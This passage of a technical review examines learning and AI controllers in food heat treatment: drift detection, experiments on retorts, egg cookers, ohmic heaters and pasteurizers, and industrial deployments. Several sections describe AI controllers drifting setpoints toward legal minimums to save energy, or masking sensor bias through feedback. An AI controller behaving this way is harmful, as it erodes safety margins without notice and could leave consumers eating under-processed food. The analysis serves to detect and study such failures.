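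A chart of the distance to the limit can allow deliberate setpoint changes if it counts only shortfalls. Suppose the plant has approved a minimum setpoint of 72.65 °C, which is 0.65 °C above the critical limit. A one-sided CUSUM chart uses 0.65 °C as its reference and adds to its total only when the distance is smaller than that. The AI controller can change the setpoint above the approved minimum without causing alarms. If the controller can also change the flow, the plant should chart the heat treatment using the joint constraint on temperature and holding time instead of temperature alone.

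This design gives no warning while the setpoint drifts within the permitted range. In the dairy, a chart based on the operating limit of 73 °C would not signal for the first ten weeks. A trend line gives earlier warning. After four weeks, the setpoint is 1.9 °C above the legal minimum and has been falling by 0.1 °C a week. At that rate, it will reach the minimum in about 19 weeks. An operator may find this estimate more useful than a CUSUM total. The estimate is uncertain at first and assumes a constant rate of drift, but the rate may change if the controller responds to energy prices.

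### Learned detectors on simulated and real plants

Machine learning can extend residual monitoring to hundreds of sensors for which nobody has written equations. A common type of model is trained on fault-free data to reproduce normal readings. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) explains that these detectors flag a fault when the reconstruction error, the difference between the actual and reproduced readings, exceeds a set threshold. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses straight-line relationships between sensors, while neural networks can also learn curved relationships and patterns over time.

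Researchers usually test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 computer model of a chemical plant with a standard set of 20 faults. Methods do not always perform well even on this benchmark. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.77 across the 20 faults for a neural network that also learns how the sensors are connected. The standard test data also cover only 48 hours, which is too short to show much about detecting slow drift. In that time, the dairy's setpoint would fall by about 0.03 °C.

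Performance drops further on real equipment. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on data from two distillation processes in a university pilot plant. Average scores were far below those commonly reported for the simulator, and no detector was best throughout. Simple techniques such as PCA often did as well as more complex models or better, according to the *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026). The data are in a public collection described in *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025), so a vendor could test a detector on them before offering it to a food plant.

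Blakely's tests are more relevant to drift because he made the same kinds of changes to data from both the Tennessee Eastman simulator and a real plant. The real plant is a test loop at a US national laboratory that circulates hot liquid sodium and records 143 signals. He compared 11 detectors and set each one's threshold for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best classical detector and the best neural network flagged at the second of four severity levels.

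| Change to the data | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps in the signal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small, occasional setpoint changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related signals moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The neural networks flagged all the drifting readings on the simulator but only a tenth of those on the real plant. A limit alarm, which goes off only when a signal leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms but had a median detection rate of zero at the three lower severity levels. The comparison somewhat favours the classical methods, because it included four of them and only two neural networks. Even so, plant operators who want to detect drift should probably try PCA before paying for a neural network.

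The classical methods' perfect scores may not carry over to a food plant with an AI controller. Blakely altered the data after it was recorded, so no controller responded to the changes. A drifting sensor in his data shows a drifting reading, whereas a working control loop would have held the reading at the setpoint. The detectors were also trained on the period they were tested on, so the results do not show whether the detectors would still work months later. Over 96% of the labelled stretches of plant data were steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns, so the data cannot test Blakely's expectation that learned models will do better than simple ones in plants that change state often. Many food plants are of this kind, stopping for cleaning every day and switching products several times a week.

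Drift is harder to detect than a sudden fault of the same final size, because it begins at zero. In a test on a ventilation system, *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) simulated a sensor that drifted by 2.5 °C over two days. Ordinary PCA flagged only 111 of 1,032 faulty readings. This low share matters less if the flagged readings come early enough to act on, so a plant should ask how large the error was at the first reliable alarm.

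Other detectors check for model drift by testing whether recent inputs still resemble the training data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. The population stability index, which sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With only 50 records, chance differences alone bring the index close to its usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions at the point where they differ most, gave the best balance between false alarms and missed drift, and detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of days.

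Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of variables, greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction. Census records, unlike plant data, are independent of each other, so these detectors would probably raise more false alarms on correlated temperatures.

Published detection rates transfer poorly between plants, so a plant needs to measure its own. It can do this safely by making the control thermometer read 0.5 °C too low for a day. The controller will then heat the juice to 0.5 °C above the setpoint, which uses a little more steam and slightly harms the flavour. If the energy-balance chart has not raised an alarm by the end of the day, it would probably also miss the dangerous error of the same size, in which the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high and the juice is underheated.

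## Experiments with learning controllers in food processing

Researchers have tried learning controllers on canning retorts, an egg cooker, an ohmic heater and a pasteurizer, sometimes only in simulation. Most studies measured how closely a temperature followed its target, and some also estimated energy use or cost. Only the egg study measured the temperature inside the food, and none counted bacteria while the learning controller was running.

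### Q-learning on canning retorts

In 2008, Syafiie, Vilas and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control Based on Reinforcement Learning for Batch Thermal Sterilization*, applied Q-learning to a simulated retort holding 100 cans. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a score Q for every combination of a situation s and an action a. After each action, the software updates the score:

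Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best score available there. The learning rate α sets how fast scores change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the simulated retort, the situations were 81 bands of temperature error. The controller gained 1 point for reaching the target band of 120 to 122 °C and lost 2 for staying where it was or moving away. After several batches, it kept the retort within that band. The simulation also supplied the temperature inside the cans.

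Syafiie, Tadeo and colleagues (2010) then tested the method on a real retort, about a metre long, in a laboratory in Vigo, Spain, as reported in *Learning Control for Batch Thermal Sterilization of Canned Foods*. They first trained the controller on a simulated retort to avoid ruining cans while it learned. On the real retort, the temperature reached its target in 2 minutes and settled within 7, overshooting by at most 3 °C.

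The target band was now 2 °C either side of the setpoint, and within it the controller was not allowed to move the steam valve. With the z-value of 10 °C used for canned food, a retort at the bottom of that band delivers only 63% of the intended lethality per minute, and the controller would not correct it. A canner could compensate by setting the target 2 °C above the validated temperature. The controller also acted on the average temperature in the basket, although the coldest can determines whether the batch is safe. The study concludes that the method allows safe consumption of the food, but its laboratory results consist only of temperatures, pressures and valve positions.

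*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (Siraskar, 2020) reviewed the 2008 study and noted that it neither analysed the controller's stability nor compared it with a PID controller. PID, the standard industrial method, responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In Siraskar's valve simulation, a learned controller followed a changing target more closely, but PID coped better with disturbances. Coping with disturbances probably matters more for a plant that holds one temperature all day.

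### An egg cooker trained in simulation

Podržaj, Kozjek and colleagues (2025) went further in *AI Control for Pasteurized Soft-Boiled Eggs* by using real equipment. Their cooker, built at the University of Ljubljana, takes up to 30 eggs. A 3.6 kW heater warms the water around them, and a valve lets in cold water from a surrounding tank. The water goes to 90 °C for one minute, then to 60 °C for ten, and finally to 57 °C, where the eggs can wait for up to six hours. Earlier microbiological tests support this temperature profile. The margin for error is small because cooler water may leave *Salmonella* alive and hotter water hardens the yolk.

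An older version of the cooker used fuzzy logic, which turns rules of thumb such as "if the temperature is too low, increase the heater power" into control actions. It worked in the laboratory but less well in kitchens, where cooks made partial loads, rooms were warm and limescale built up on the heater. Some users found their eggs too firm and cut the time at 90 °C to the minimum, which may have compromised pasteurization. An AI controller rewarded for soft yolks could move a validated process towards its limit in the same way.

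The new controller is a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of scores with a small neural network that has two hidden layers of 64 units. Every second, it receives the last ten seconds of temperatures, targets, slopes, and heater and valve states, then sets the heater on or off and the valve open or closed.

Podržaj and colleagues trained it for 10 million simulated seconds, or about 116 days of cooking, which took four hours on a workstation. The simulator changed the equipment at the start of each episode so that the policy would not depend on one exact machine:

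| Simulated property | Range |
|---|---|
| Heated water, including an allowance for the eggs | 5 to 12 kg |
| Heater power | 2.3 to 4.8 kW |
| Cold-water temperature | 10 to 35 °C |
| Cold-water flow | 0.1 to 0.3 kg/s |
| Delay before heating takes effect | 1 to 4 s |
| Delay before cooling takes effect | 1 to 3 s |
| Random thermometer noise (standard deviation) | 0.01 to 0.05 °C |

Limescale appears here only as a longer heating delay. The thermometer readings are noisy but correct on average, so the policy was never exposed to a sensor that read consistently high.

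The team chose the best policy saved during training and transferred it to the real cooker, where it no longer learned. Hand-written rules limited its actions. The heater ran at full power until the water reached 87 °C, and the network took over only when the temperature was within 3 °C of its target. In tests on the machine, the team found that the cooling was too strong, so they added a rule that the valve could open only 20% of the way when the temperature was within 2 °C of the target.

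The simulator's equations show why this rule was necessary. With typical values, one second of heating warms the water by about 0.11 °C, but one second with the valve fully open cools it by about 1.1 °C. No policy could hold the water to a tenth of a degree with cooling steps that large. At 20% the step is about 0.2 °C, close to the 0.17 °C drop the team recorded after one brief opening. Podržaj and colleagues describe the transfer as needing no fine-tuning, which is true of the network, but the controller as a whole needed this rule.

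#### Errors in simulation and on the machine

The study measured accuracy as mean squared error, the average squared difference between the measured and target temperatures, from the moment cooling to 60 °C began. The error was between 0.027 and 0.029 over 300 simulated runs. On the real cooker it was 0.062 with the smallest load and 0.060 with the largest. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 0.17 °C in simulation and 0.25 °C on the real cooker. That is a small gap for a policy that had never controlled the real machine, although two runs are little evidence of how much performance varies. The study gives no comparable figure for the fuzzy controller, so it doesn't show how much learning improved on the old rules.

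During the 60 °C hold, the temperature once stayed within 0.03 °C of a steady value for 50 seconds, but that value was about 0.04 °C below the target. Podržaj and colleagues think the reward was the most likely cause, because it favored steadiness as well as accuracy. Their published formula supports this. Any error below 0.05 °C earns 460 points a second, and a steady temperature earns another 100. Moving from 59.96 to 60.00 °C would add only 0.04 points a second. Switching the heater on for one second and off again would lose at least 30 points, because the formula also rewards leaving the equipment idle and unchanged. Recovering those points would take over 12 minutes, which is longer than the ten-minute hold.

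An offset of 0.04 °C is harmless because, with a z-value of 7 °C, it reduces the killing effect by only about 1%. But the designers did not choose this offset, and its size depends on the tolerance in the reward. If the full bonus had covered any error up to 0.5 °C, the water could have settled 0.5 °C low and lost 15% of the killing effect, while the temperature chart still looked steady.

#### From the sensor to the yolk

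The control sensor was near the heater. Podržaj and colleagues also measured the temperature at the centre of the container, where it fluctuated much more than at the sensor because the pump was not circulating the water evenly. They concluded that even careful temperature control was then of questionable value except near the sensor. Further training would not have solved this, because the network received no measurements from the rest of the water.

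They changed the hardware instead. Water now entered at the top of the vessel, a simpler valve improved circulation during cooling, and better insulation reduced heat loss. Thermal images then showed a nearly uniform temperature. To check the food itself, they drilled through an eggshell, placed a thermocouple in the centre of the yolk and sealed the hole with glue. The yolk stayed at 60 °C or above for 12.25 minutes, longer than their criterion of 10 minutes.

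This is the best evidence of pasteurization in any of these studies because it was measured in the food with a sensor the controller did not use. It is still a temperature profile from a single yolk. The egg started at 3 °C, a degree colder than is standard in industrial kitchens, which made the test slightly harder. However, the criterion and the water's setpoint were both 60 °C, so there was a margin in time but none in temperature. If the probe read a few tenths of a degree high, a yolk that fell short could have appeared to meet the criterion.

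The published comparison of loads covers 2,400 seconds (40 minutes), although one of the original complaints was about eggs kept warm for up to six hours. Podržaj and colleagues did not test the policy outside the ranges used in training. They acknowledge that hardware failures could take a cooker outside those ranges, and they plan to run such tests and add further safety measures before selling the product.

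### Ohmic heating and pasteurizers

An ohmic heater passes an electric current through food, which warms up because of its electrical resistance. Javed, Luke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Intelligent Control of Continuous Flow Ohmic Heating Systems*, collected data from a pilot-scale heater at Sheffield Hallam University while it processed sweet and sour sauce. They used the data to train two neural controllers, then compared them with PID on a simulated heater. One, NARMA-L2, uses a learned model of the heater to calculate the voltage that should bring the sauce to its target temperature. The other learns to make the heater follow a reference model of the desired response.

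In a simulated run from 16 to 95 °C, NARMA-L2 settled in 68 seconds without overshoot. The reference-model controller took 94 seconds, and PID took 163 with an overshoot of 2.1%. A fast start is useful because a plant has to discard or reheat sauce that leaves before the heater is hot enough. Part of NARMA-L2's advantage over PID may come from the PID settings, which Javed and colleagues say they did not intend as the best possible. They used a textbook tuning rule that tends to produce an aggressive response.

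The energy saving is less convincing. Between seconds 71 and 400, which the study treats as steady operation, NARMA-L2 used 2.2% less electricity than PID. But PID was still settling until second 163, so this period includes its overshoot. NARMA-L2 used more power at the start, and 1.8% more electricity over the whole 400 seconds. Once both controllers hold the same sauce at the same temperature and flow, the sauce absorbs the same heat, so the difference in electricity use should largely disappear. The study nevertheless extrapolates the saving to a year of continuous operation.

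All three controllers remained stable when Javed and colleagues varied the sauce's conductivity, inlet temperature and flow, and when they added random sensor noise of 0.5 °C. The researchers did not calculate lethality. Their highest flow was three times their lowest, so sauce at the same temperature would spend only a third as long in a given holding tube.

*Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo, 2025) describes a controller that minimizes cost instead of tracking a target temperature. The researchers used about half an hour of data from a laboratory pasteurizer in Bratislava to train a neural network that converts its three measured temperatures into 26 numbers. These numbers change in a nearly linear way, which makes planning ahead much easier to compute. The model's average prediction error was 0.42 °C, compared with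 0.76 °C for a conventional model fitted to the same data. They tested the controller on a third, more accurate neural model instead of the real pasteurizer. Because this model was also trained on that short data set, it could not reproduce deposits or wear that take weeks to develop.

The controller treats its minimum temperature, 72.5 °C at the holding tube, as a soft constraint, using the penalty method described earlier. The penalty is small for temperatures up to half a degree below the minimum, with a coefficient 1.3 times that for heater power. Below 72.0 °C the coefficient rises to 105 times that for heater power, to represent product that the plant must throw away. This makes economic sense if a separate device reliably diverts that product. Without such a device, the formula would penalize selling the product but not rule it out.

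In four simulated hours with a cold start and a ten-minute pump failure, the new controller reduced total cost by 32% compared with the same controller using the conventional model, mostly because it underheated less product. In steady operation it also used 10.2% less electricity because it ran at a different operating point. It is unclear whether that point was closer to the limit. Penalties for entering the half-degree band fell almost to zero at the holding tube but rose nearly sixfold at the heat exchanger's outlet.

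The design also includes a filter that could hide sensor drift. The filter compares predictions with readings, treats any lasting difference as a disturbance, and corrects later predictions for it. If the thermometer slowly began to read high, the filter would treat the error as a disturbance and the controller would heat less. Plants could record the estimated disturbance and use it as a warning. A steady rise would mean that the thermometer or the heater had changed, and an engineer would have to find out which. Valábek and colleagues have not yet run the controller on the real unit.

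*Quadratic dynamic predictive control framework for continuous high-temperature-short-time pasteurization process* (Indumathy, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) compares several controllers for a milk pasteurizer, including one built directly from plant data. It ranks them by integral absolute error, which adds up the size of the temperature error over time. This measure treats a minute at half a degree too cold the same as a minute at half a degree too hot. A controller could therefore rank above another while delivering less lethality.

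### Learning a recipe instead of moving the valves

A structure tested in a study from the chemical industry may suit food plants better. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Experts wrote a three-phase recipe, and the learned policy filled in 14 values, such as a temperature setpoint or the rate at which to increase the feed. Ordinary controllers carried out the recipe.

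In 50 test batches, this approach broke no constraints and finished over an hour sooner on average than a fixed recipe. Reinforcement learning that controlled the reactor directly did much worse. Only 58 of 288 such policies completed all 50 batches, and the best of those broke a constraint in 1.54% of the states it visited. Fifty batches without a violation are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 6% of batches. The recipe policies also learned about constraints through penalties, so their structure made violations less likely but did not rule them out.

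This approach would appeal to a canner because 14 numbers per batch are easy to check. A process authority could approve a range for each number, or a list of permitted combinations, and a simple program could reject anything else before the cook began. A policy that chooses a valve position every second has no comparable set of numbers to approve in advance. The result would need to be repeated on a retort, because a polymer reactor has different dynamics and its process doesn't have to kill bacteria.

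### Short runs and missing faults

The table compares how long the runs lasted and what researchers changed during them. It includes one study of cleaning, discussed below.

| Study | Where the controller ran | Length of run | Changes or faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syafiie and colleagues | Laboratory retort | About 35 minutes | New setpoint |
| Podržaj and colleagues | Egg cooker | 40 minutes | Small and large loads |
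| Javed and colleagues | Simulated ohmic heater | 400 seconds | Conductivity, flow, inlet temperature, noise, setpoint |
| Valábek and colleagues | Simulated pasteurizer | 4 hours | Cold start, pump failure |
| Brandner and Lucia | Simulated reactor | 50 batches | Different starting conditions |
| González-Potes and colleagues | Cleaning circuits in a beverage plant | 8 to 11 minutes per controlled test | Three pipe layouts |

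In four hours, the imaginary dairy's setpoint would fall by about 0.002 °C, so none of these tests could have revealed drift that slow. Most of the controllers also stopped learning before the test began, which removes one of the main causes of drift. The retort controller was designed to keep updating its table, but half an hour is too short to show the long-term effect of those updates.

The cleaning study comes closest to a long trial. González-Potes, Felix-Cuadras and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control*, trained two cooperating controllers in simulation to run the pumps that circulate cleaning liquid. The controllers kept 85 to 92% of their simulated performance on real equipment without retuning, and the plant has used them since July 2025. In the controlled tests, flow never fell below the required 1.5 litres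 a second. The design also removes 70% of the sensors that touch the liquid, and software reconstructs the missing measurements afterwards with 91 to 96% accuracy. This reduces maintenance and the number of places where contamination can occur, but it also leaves fewer independent readings that could expose drift. An error of 4 to 9% may be acceptable for a cleaning flow, but it would use up much of the margin for a pasteurizer's holding time.

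No published trial on food equipment appears to have tested a learning controller with a slowly drifting thermometer, or with deposits building up over weeks of operation. Random noise is a poor substitute for drift because, unlike a bias, it averages out. Sensor bias has been studied on other equipment. *Fault-Aware Hybrid MPC–Reinforcement Learning Framework for Adaptive Sensor Bias Handling*, by Amna, Zeeshan and Raheel, combines predictive control with reinforcement learning for an industrial furnace whose temperature sensor is biased. Some branches of food processing do not yet have a controller to test. The review *Smart Egg Processing in the Digital Food Era, Part II* found no study in which a real-time sensor directly adjusted a non-thermal treatment of eggs, such as ultrasound or high pressure.

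A further weakness is that success is usually measured by tracking error at the controlled sensor, where feedback hides sensor drift. Tracking error would look excellent even if the sensor had drifted, which is the case that matters most. The team found the egg cooker's uneven water temperature only because they had put a second thermometer elsewhere.

### An experiment that would test for drift

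A research group could fill this gap by running three identical pilot pasteurizers for six months and discarding the milk. The first would have an AI controller that keeps learning, the second a frozen copy of the same controller, and the third an ordinary controller with a fixed setpoint of 74 °C. Each would keep a flow diversion device with its own sensor.

The lines would run without interference for the first month, to show how much each one varies. Someone outside the team would then introduce faults on dates unknown to the operators. The most important fault would be a control thermometer whose reading rises by 0.04 °C a week, or about half a degree in three months. Others could include a replacement steam valve that opens faster, a doubled energy price in the controller's objective, and postponed cleaning, so that real deposits form. Each fault should affect all three lines. The group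 should also test each fault separately, because deposits and a drifting thermometer can partly cancel each other out in the steam data.

An independent monitor would record the true temperature at the end of each holding tube, and the controller should have no access to its data. A second flow measurement would reveal shorter holding times. To detect deposits, the group could try the approach in Fraunhofer IVV's *Predictive fouling detection with AI models*, a German project developing a monitor that uses four temperature sensors clamped to the outside of a heat exchanger's pipes. The main results would be the hours each line spent below its operating and critical limits, the lethality delivered, and the number of days before any alarm.

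To check whether the calculated lethality matched the actual killing of cells, the group could add a harmless surrogate organism with heat resistance similar to that of the target bacteria and count the survivors. If the normal process reduces the surrogate by a factor of 100,000, or five tenfold reductions, and the z-value is 7 °C, milk that is 0.5 °C too cool would achieve only 4.2 tenfold reductions. If repeated counts vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 tenfold reductions, testing three samples from each condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For milk that is 0.1 °C too cool, the same chance of detection would require more than 50 samples from each condition. The group would therefore need to rely on the independent thermometer to detect drift and use the surrogate for occasional confirmation.

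Comparing the lines would help to identify the cause. If only the learning line moved towards the limit, continued learning would be the likely reason. If both AI lines moved after the energy price changed, the cause would be their shared objective. If all three lines delivered cooler milk as the thermometer drifted, the cause would be the sensor rather than the AI, and calibrating the sensor better would improve safety more than improving the algorithm. A peculiarity of one machine could still distort the results, so the group should swap the controllers between lines and repeat the trial before drawing firm conclusions.

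## Evidence from working plants and from under-processing incidents

Food companies already run AI on production lines, and at least one milk-powder plant lets software change setpoints automatically. Almost all the public information about these installations comes from the companies that sold or bought them. Public evidence about under-heated food comes mainly from investigations that began after people fell ill.

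### Advice to operators on a Pringles line

The Pringles factory in Kutno, Poland, uses AI to predict how its dough will behave. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Can AI unlock your factory’s hidden capacity?* (2026), sensors, lasers and cameras collect about 200 data points every millisecond. A model analyses variables such as temperature, humidity and protein content, and a digital twin simulates the dough moving down the line. When the model finds an anomaly, it recommends a change, such as more water or oil, and an operator decides whether to make it.

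Siemens spent four years developing the system with Kellanova, which then owned Pringles. Siemens reports 10% more capacity, 13% less waste and 7% better energy efficiency. BakeryandSnacks notes that nobody has independently checked these figures and that the companies have not published baseline volumes or reject rates. The dough model also doesn't account for the whole 10% capacity gain, because Siemens attributes that gain to digital twins, simulation and AI together, and includes faster filling and packaging. The system runs on one line so far, with Belgium next and the US expected to follow in 2027.

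The supplier's brochure, Siemens' *Bigger crunch, smaller footprint* (2026), gives Pringles production as more than 100 million tons a year. That would be about 12 kg for every person on Earth, so the brochure's other figures may also be unreliable.

The brochure also describes a separate energy model. Plant director Ronny Matthijs says it uses yesterday's and today's performance to predict a target for tomorrow, which the operations staff then try to meet. When a target follows recent performance, each saving can become the baseline for the next. If every target were 0.1% below the previous day's energy use and the staff always met it, consumption would fall by 31% in a year, and long before then they would have to fry at a lower temperature or for less time. The real model may well allow for production volume and have no downward trend, but Siemens does not publish the formula or mention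 any safety limits.

Kellanova's senior engineering director, Jan Laenen, thinks the line could eventually handle two or three potato varieties and still make the same crisp. This would help when harvests are poor. It could also bring in raw materials that the original process tests did not cover, and the finished crisp might still look and taste right.

### Automatic setpoints in a milk-powder dryer

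The Michigan Milk Producers Association, a farmers' cooperative, gives its software more freedom. At its plant in Ovid, a system called OptiPartner has adjusted the setpoints of a spray dryer since 2021, according to its supplier, the equipment maker GEA. A spray dryer makes milk powder by spraying concentrated milk into hot air. OptiPartner combines physical equations with data from the plant to predict what the dryer will do next. GEA advertises an adjustment every 20 seconds, which is too often for an operator to approve each one.

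Some of the profit comes from leaving more water in the powder. In GEA's *Optimization in spray drying starts with understanding*, product manager Signe Munch describes the aim for moisture as "staying just below the limit". This is the "squeeze and shift" rule applied commercially, since steadier control allows a smaller margin below the limit. Suppose a powder may contain at most 4.0% water, and its moisture varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A margin of three standard deviations puts the average at 3.4%. GEA promises up to 80% more stability but doesn't define stability. If it means a standard deviation 80% smaller, the average can rise to 3.88%. The same milk then makes 0.5% more powder, which for a dryer producing 5 tonnes an hour means an extra 25 kg of water sold every hour.

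The smaller margin makes the plant more dependent on its moisture meter. If the meter read 0.2 points low, the old setting would give powder with 3.6% water, well within the limit, but the new one would give 4.08%, which is over it. Exceeding this limit is less serious than a fault in a pasteurizer, because dairies normally pasteurize milk before drying it, and slightly damp powder mainly has a shorter shelf life.

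The limits can also change. Under a subscription service, GEA assigns a specialist who works with the customer on "pushing the constraints of the equipment" and so defines the operating window of each line. Kristina Uhd, one of these specialists, says this work starts after commissioning. A clamp like the one described earlier gives little protection if the supplier and the site manager can renegotiate its value, so a plant would need its food-safety staff in those discussions if one of the constraints is a food-safety limit. GEA promises in a brochure that the system respects "operational constraints" but gives no values for safety limits.

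The cooperative's director of engineering, Gasper Calandrino, reports higher output, moister powder and lower energy use per tonne. He says the utility company has examined the energy savings and is considering a rebate, which gives that claim a little outside support.

### Extruders, breweries and ovens

PepsiCo makes Cheetos puffs with an extruder, a machine that forces cornmeal through a shaped opening. Microsoft's *More perfect Cheetos* describes a controller that learned to run one by reinforcement learning, using a simulator that completed a day's production in 30 seconds. At a test plant in Plano, sensors monitored qualities such as shape and density, and PepsiCo deliberately made bad product to see whether the controller could correct it. Initial results suggested that the controller also coped with new lots of cornmeal. It could recommend changes or make them itself.

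The contractor Fractal (2024) later described a deployed version that adjusts the extruder in real time. Fractal notes that this is useful because extruders of the same make and model differ slightly, and each one changes with age. But a controller that compensates for wear can also hide it. The puffs keep their shape while the settings move further from those of a new machine, so the operator sees nothing wrong. A plant should therefore chart the settings as well as the shape of the puffs.

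On PepsiCo's packaging lines, which have more than 300 adjustable parameters, AI Magazine (2025) reports that another system changes key ones without manual intervention.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa took a more cautious approach with craft beer. Labs (2026), in *AI*, describes a trial that used reinforcement learning to draw up a temperature schedule for fermentation. Experts checked the schedule, and brewers then entered it by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and Yokogawa reports that the aroma and taste stayed the same. People could review this schedule before the batch began, as they could with the polymer recipes in the previous section.

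Meat plants appear to use AI mainly for monitoring. Zachary Andrews, food-safety director at the US cured-meat maker Charcuterie Artisans, explains in Food Processing's *Seeking Even Tighter Control over Thermal Processes* (2026) that the company's models flag an oven when it takes a little longer each month to reach temperature. Nobody in the imaginary dairy makes this comparison across months. Andrews also wants each thermal process to be as short as possible, which gives his company a reason to reduce its safety margins, though its models could show those margins shrinking. Lee Koepke of Stampede Culinary Partners, which cooks food in sealed bags, describes AI that corrects a cooking cycle while it is running as a future development.

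| Installation | Who reports the results | Role of the software | Settings involved | Safety limits published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pringles line | Siemens, Kellanova | Advises | Water and oil in the dough | None |
| Milk-powder dryer | GEA and its customer | Writes setpoints | Dryer setpoints, not listed | None |
| Cheetos extruder | Microsoft, Fractal | Advises or adjusts | Extruder settings | None, only quality ranges |
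| Beer fermentation | Yokogawa | Drafts a schedule | Temperature over time | None, but experts check the schedule |

Where the last column is empty, outsiders can't tell whether the software can change a safety-relevant setting, or what would stop it. These plants may still have limits and independent sensors. Companies seldom publish their safety plans, and a customer story on a supplier's website is unlikely to include one.

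### Language-model agents

The Pringles system uses conventional machine learning, not a language model. Food companies are adopting AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and often use language models, but mostly for work other than controlling the process. *Agentic AI in food boosts decision-making* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) gives pricing and procurement as examples. Automation World's *Dr. Pepper and the Chocolate Giant* lists starting and stopping production lines among Hershey's uses of agents. This is closer to physical control, but it does not involve setting temperature, time or flow.

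No published account appears to name a food plant where a language-model agent changes process settings. This could change soon. The software company Sight Machine (2026) is introducing agents that start by recommending settings, and manufacturers can then let them control specific settings directly. Nothing technical would prevent a food manufacturer from doing this.

Trade opinion is still mostly against letting AI agents control food processes. Food Industry Executive (2026) recommends agents for tasks such as reordering stock, where a mistake costs money and can be undone, and would leave decisions that could make consumers ill to a person. Alex Pool, president of an automation firm, told Labs (2024) in *Planning for AI-based Automation Systems* that AI was fit for advice but "not ready to make changes to the real world". Models have improved a great deal since then, but TechTarget's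 *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* still lists variation in outputs between runs as a barrier in 2026. This is a practical problem for a process authority, because testing an agent once does not establish which temperature it will choose when the same situation recurs.

### Software that corrects a retort while it runs

Canners have a much older precedent. AmeriQual Foods of Evansville, Indiana, makes sauces, ready meals and military rations in sealed pouches, bowls and jars. In 1999 it installed NumeriCAL On-Line, a program that by 2001 controlled all 13 of its retorts and up to 120 loads a day, according to Food Engineering. NumeriCAL uses heat-flow equations instead of a learned model, so it is not an AI controller, but it does change the time or temperature of a safety-critical process while that process is running.

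Before each batch, a worker measures the temperature inside a sample package. The operator enters this temperature, the product and the number of containers, and the program calculates how long to heat the load at 250 °F (121.1 °C). The program can store 999 recipes, each with the product's heating rate. During the process, it tracks the lethality accumulated inside the food. If the steam supply falters, an alarm goes off, and the program calculates an equivalent process and adjusts the time or temperature so that the least-heated part of the load still reaches its target.

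AmeriQual previously used the Ball formula, a 1920s method that gives only partial credit for microbial killing while a retort heats up and cools down. NumeriCAL gives the maximum credit for both phases and holds the retort just above its minimum temperature and pressure. Jeff Cleek, a process authority and AmeriQual's vice-president for technology, estimated that the plant saved 12 to 20% of its energy and gained 7 to 10% in throughput. Much of this gain comes from removing the overcooking built into the old formula, which had also provided an unplanned safety margin.

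A plant that counts lethality from cooling towards the required F0 relies on the food cooling no faster than predicted. Suppose the centre of a package is at 120 °C when heating ends. It gains another 3.4 minutes of F0 if it cools by 1 °C a minute, but only 1.7 minutes if it cools by 2 °C a minute. The program has to turn off the steam before this lethality accrues, so cooling that is faster than predicted leaves the food short of the required F0. A controller that kept tracking the temperature could return to heating, if the plant had allowed for that.

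#### How the correction works out

Simpson and colleagues compared several ways to correct for a temperature drop during cooking. In the earlier example of a 6-minute drop in a 60-minute process, the usual industrial method extended the cook to 80 minutes, the full time needed at the lower temperature, while their proportional rule extended it to 62 minutes. The proportional rule always gave slightly more time than the "exact" correction they calculated with a heat-flow model.

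A simplified case shows why. If the food followed the retort's temperature without delay, each minute at the lower temperature would deliver 1/80 of the required lethality instead of 1/60. The six cool minutes would then be worth 4.5 normal ones, and the batch would need 1.5 extra minutes, compared with the 2 that the rule gives it. With t for the scheduled time, t_D for the equivalent time at the lower temperature and Δ for the length of the drop,

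extra time needed = Δ · (t_D − t)/t_D
extra time given = Δ · (t_D − t)/t

A cooler process takes longer, so t_D is always larger than t and the rule errs towards overcooking. The simplified case ignores the lag between the retort's temperature and the food's. Simpson and colleagues therefore simulated two extremes, a solid that heats only by conduction and a liquid that the retort keeps stirring, and assumed that other canned foods fall between them. Their computer search found no unsafe case, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

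Their other scheme keeps the original process time and raises the temperature after the drop. For a hot period as long as the drop, they derive the formula

t_H = t²/t_D

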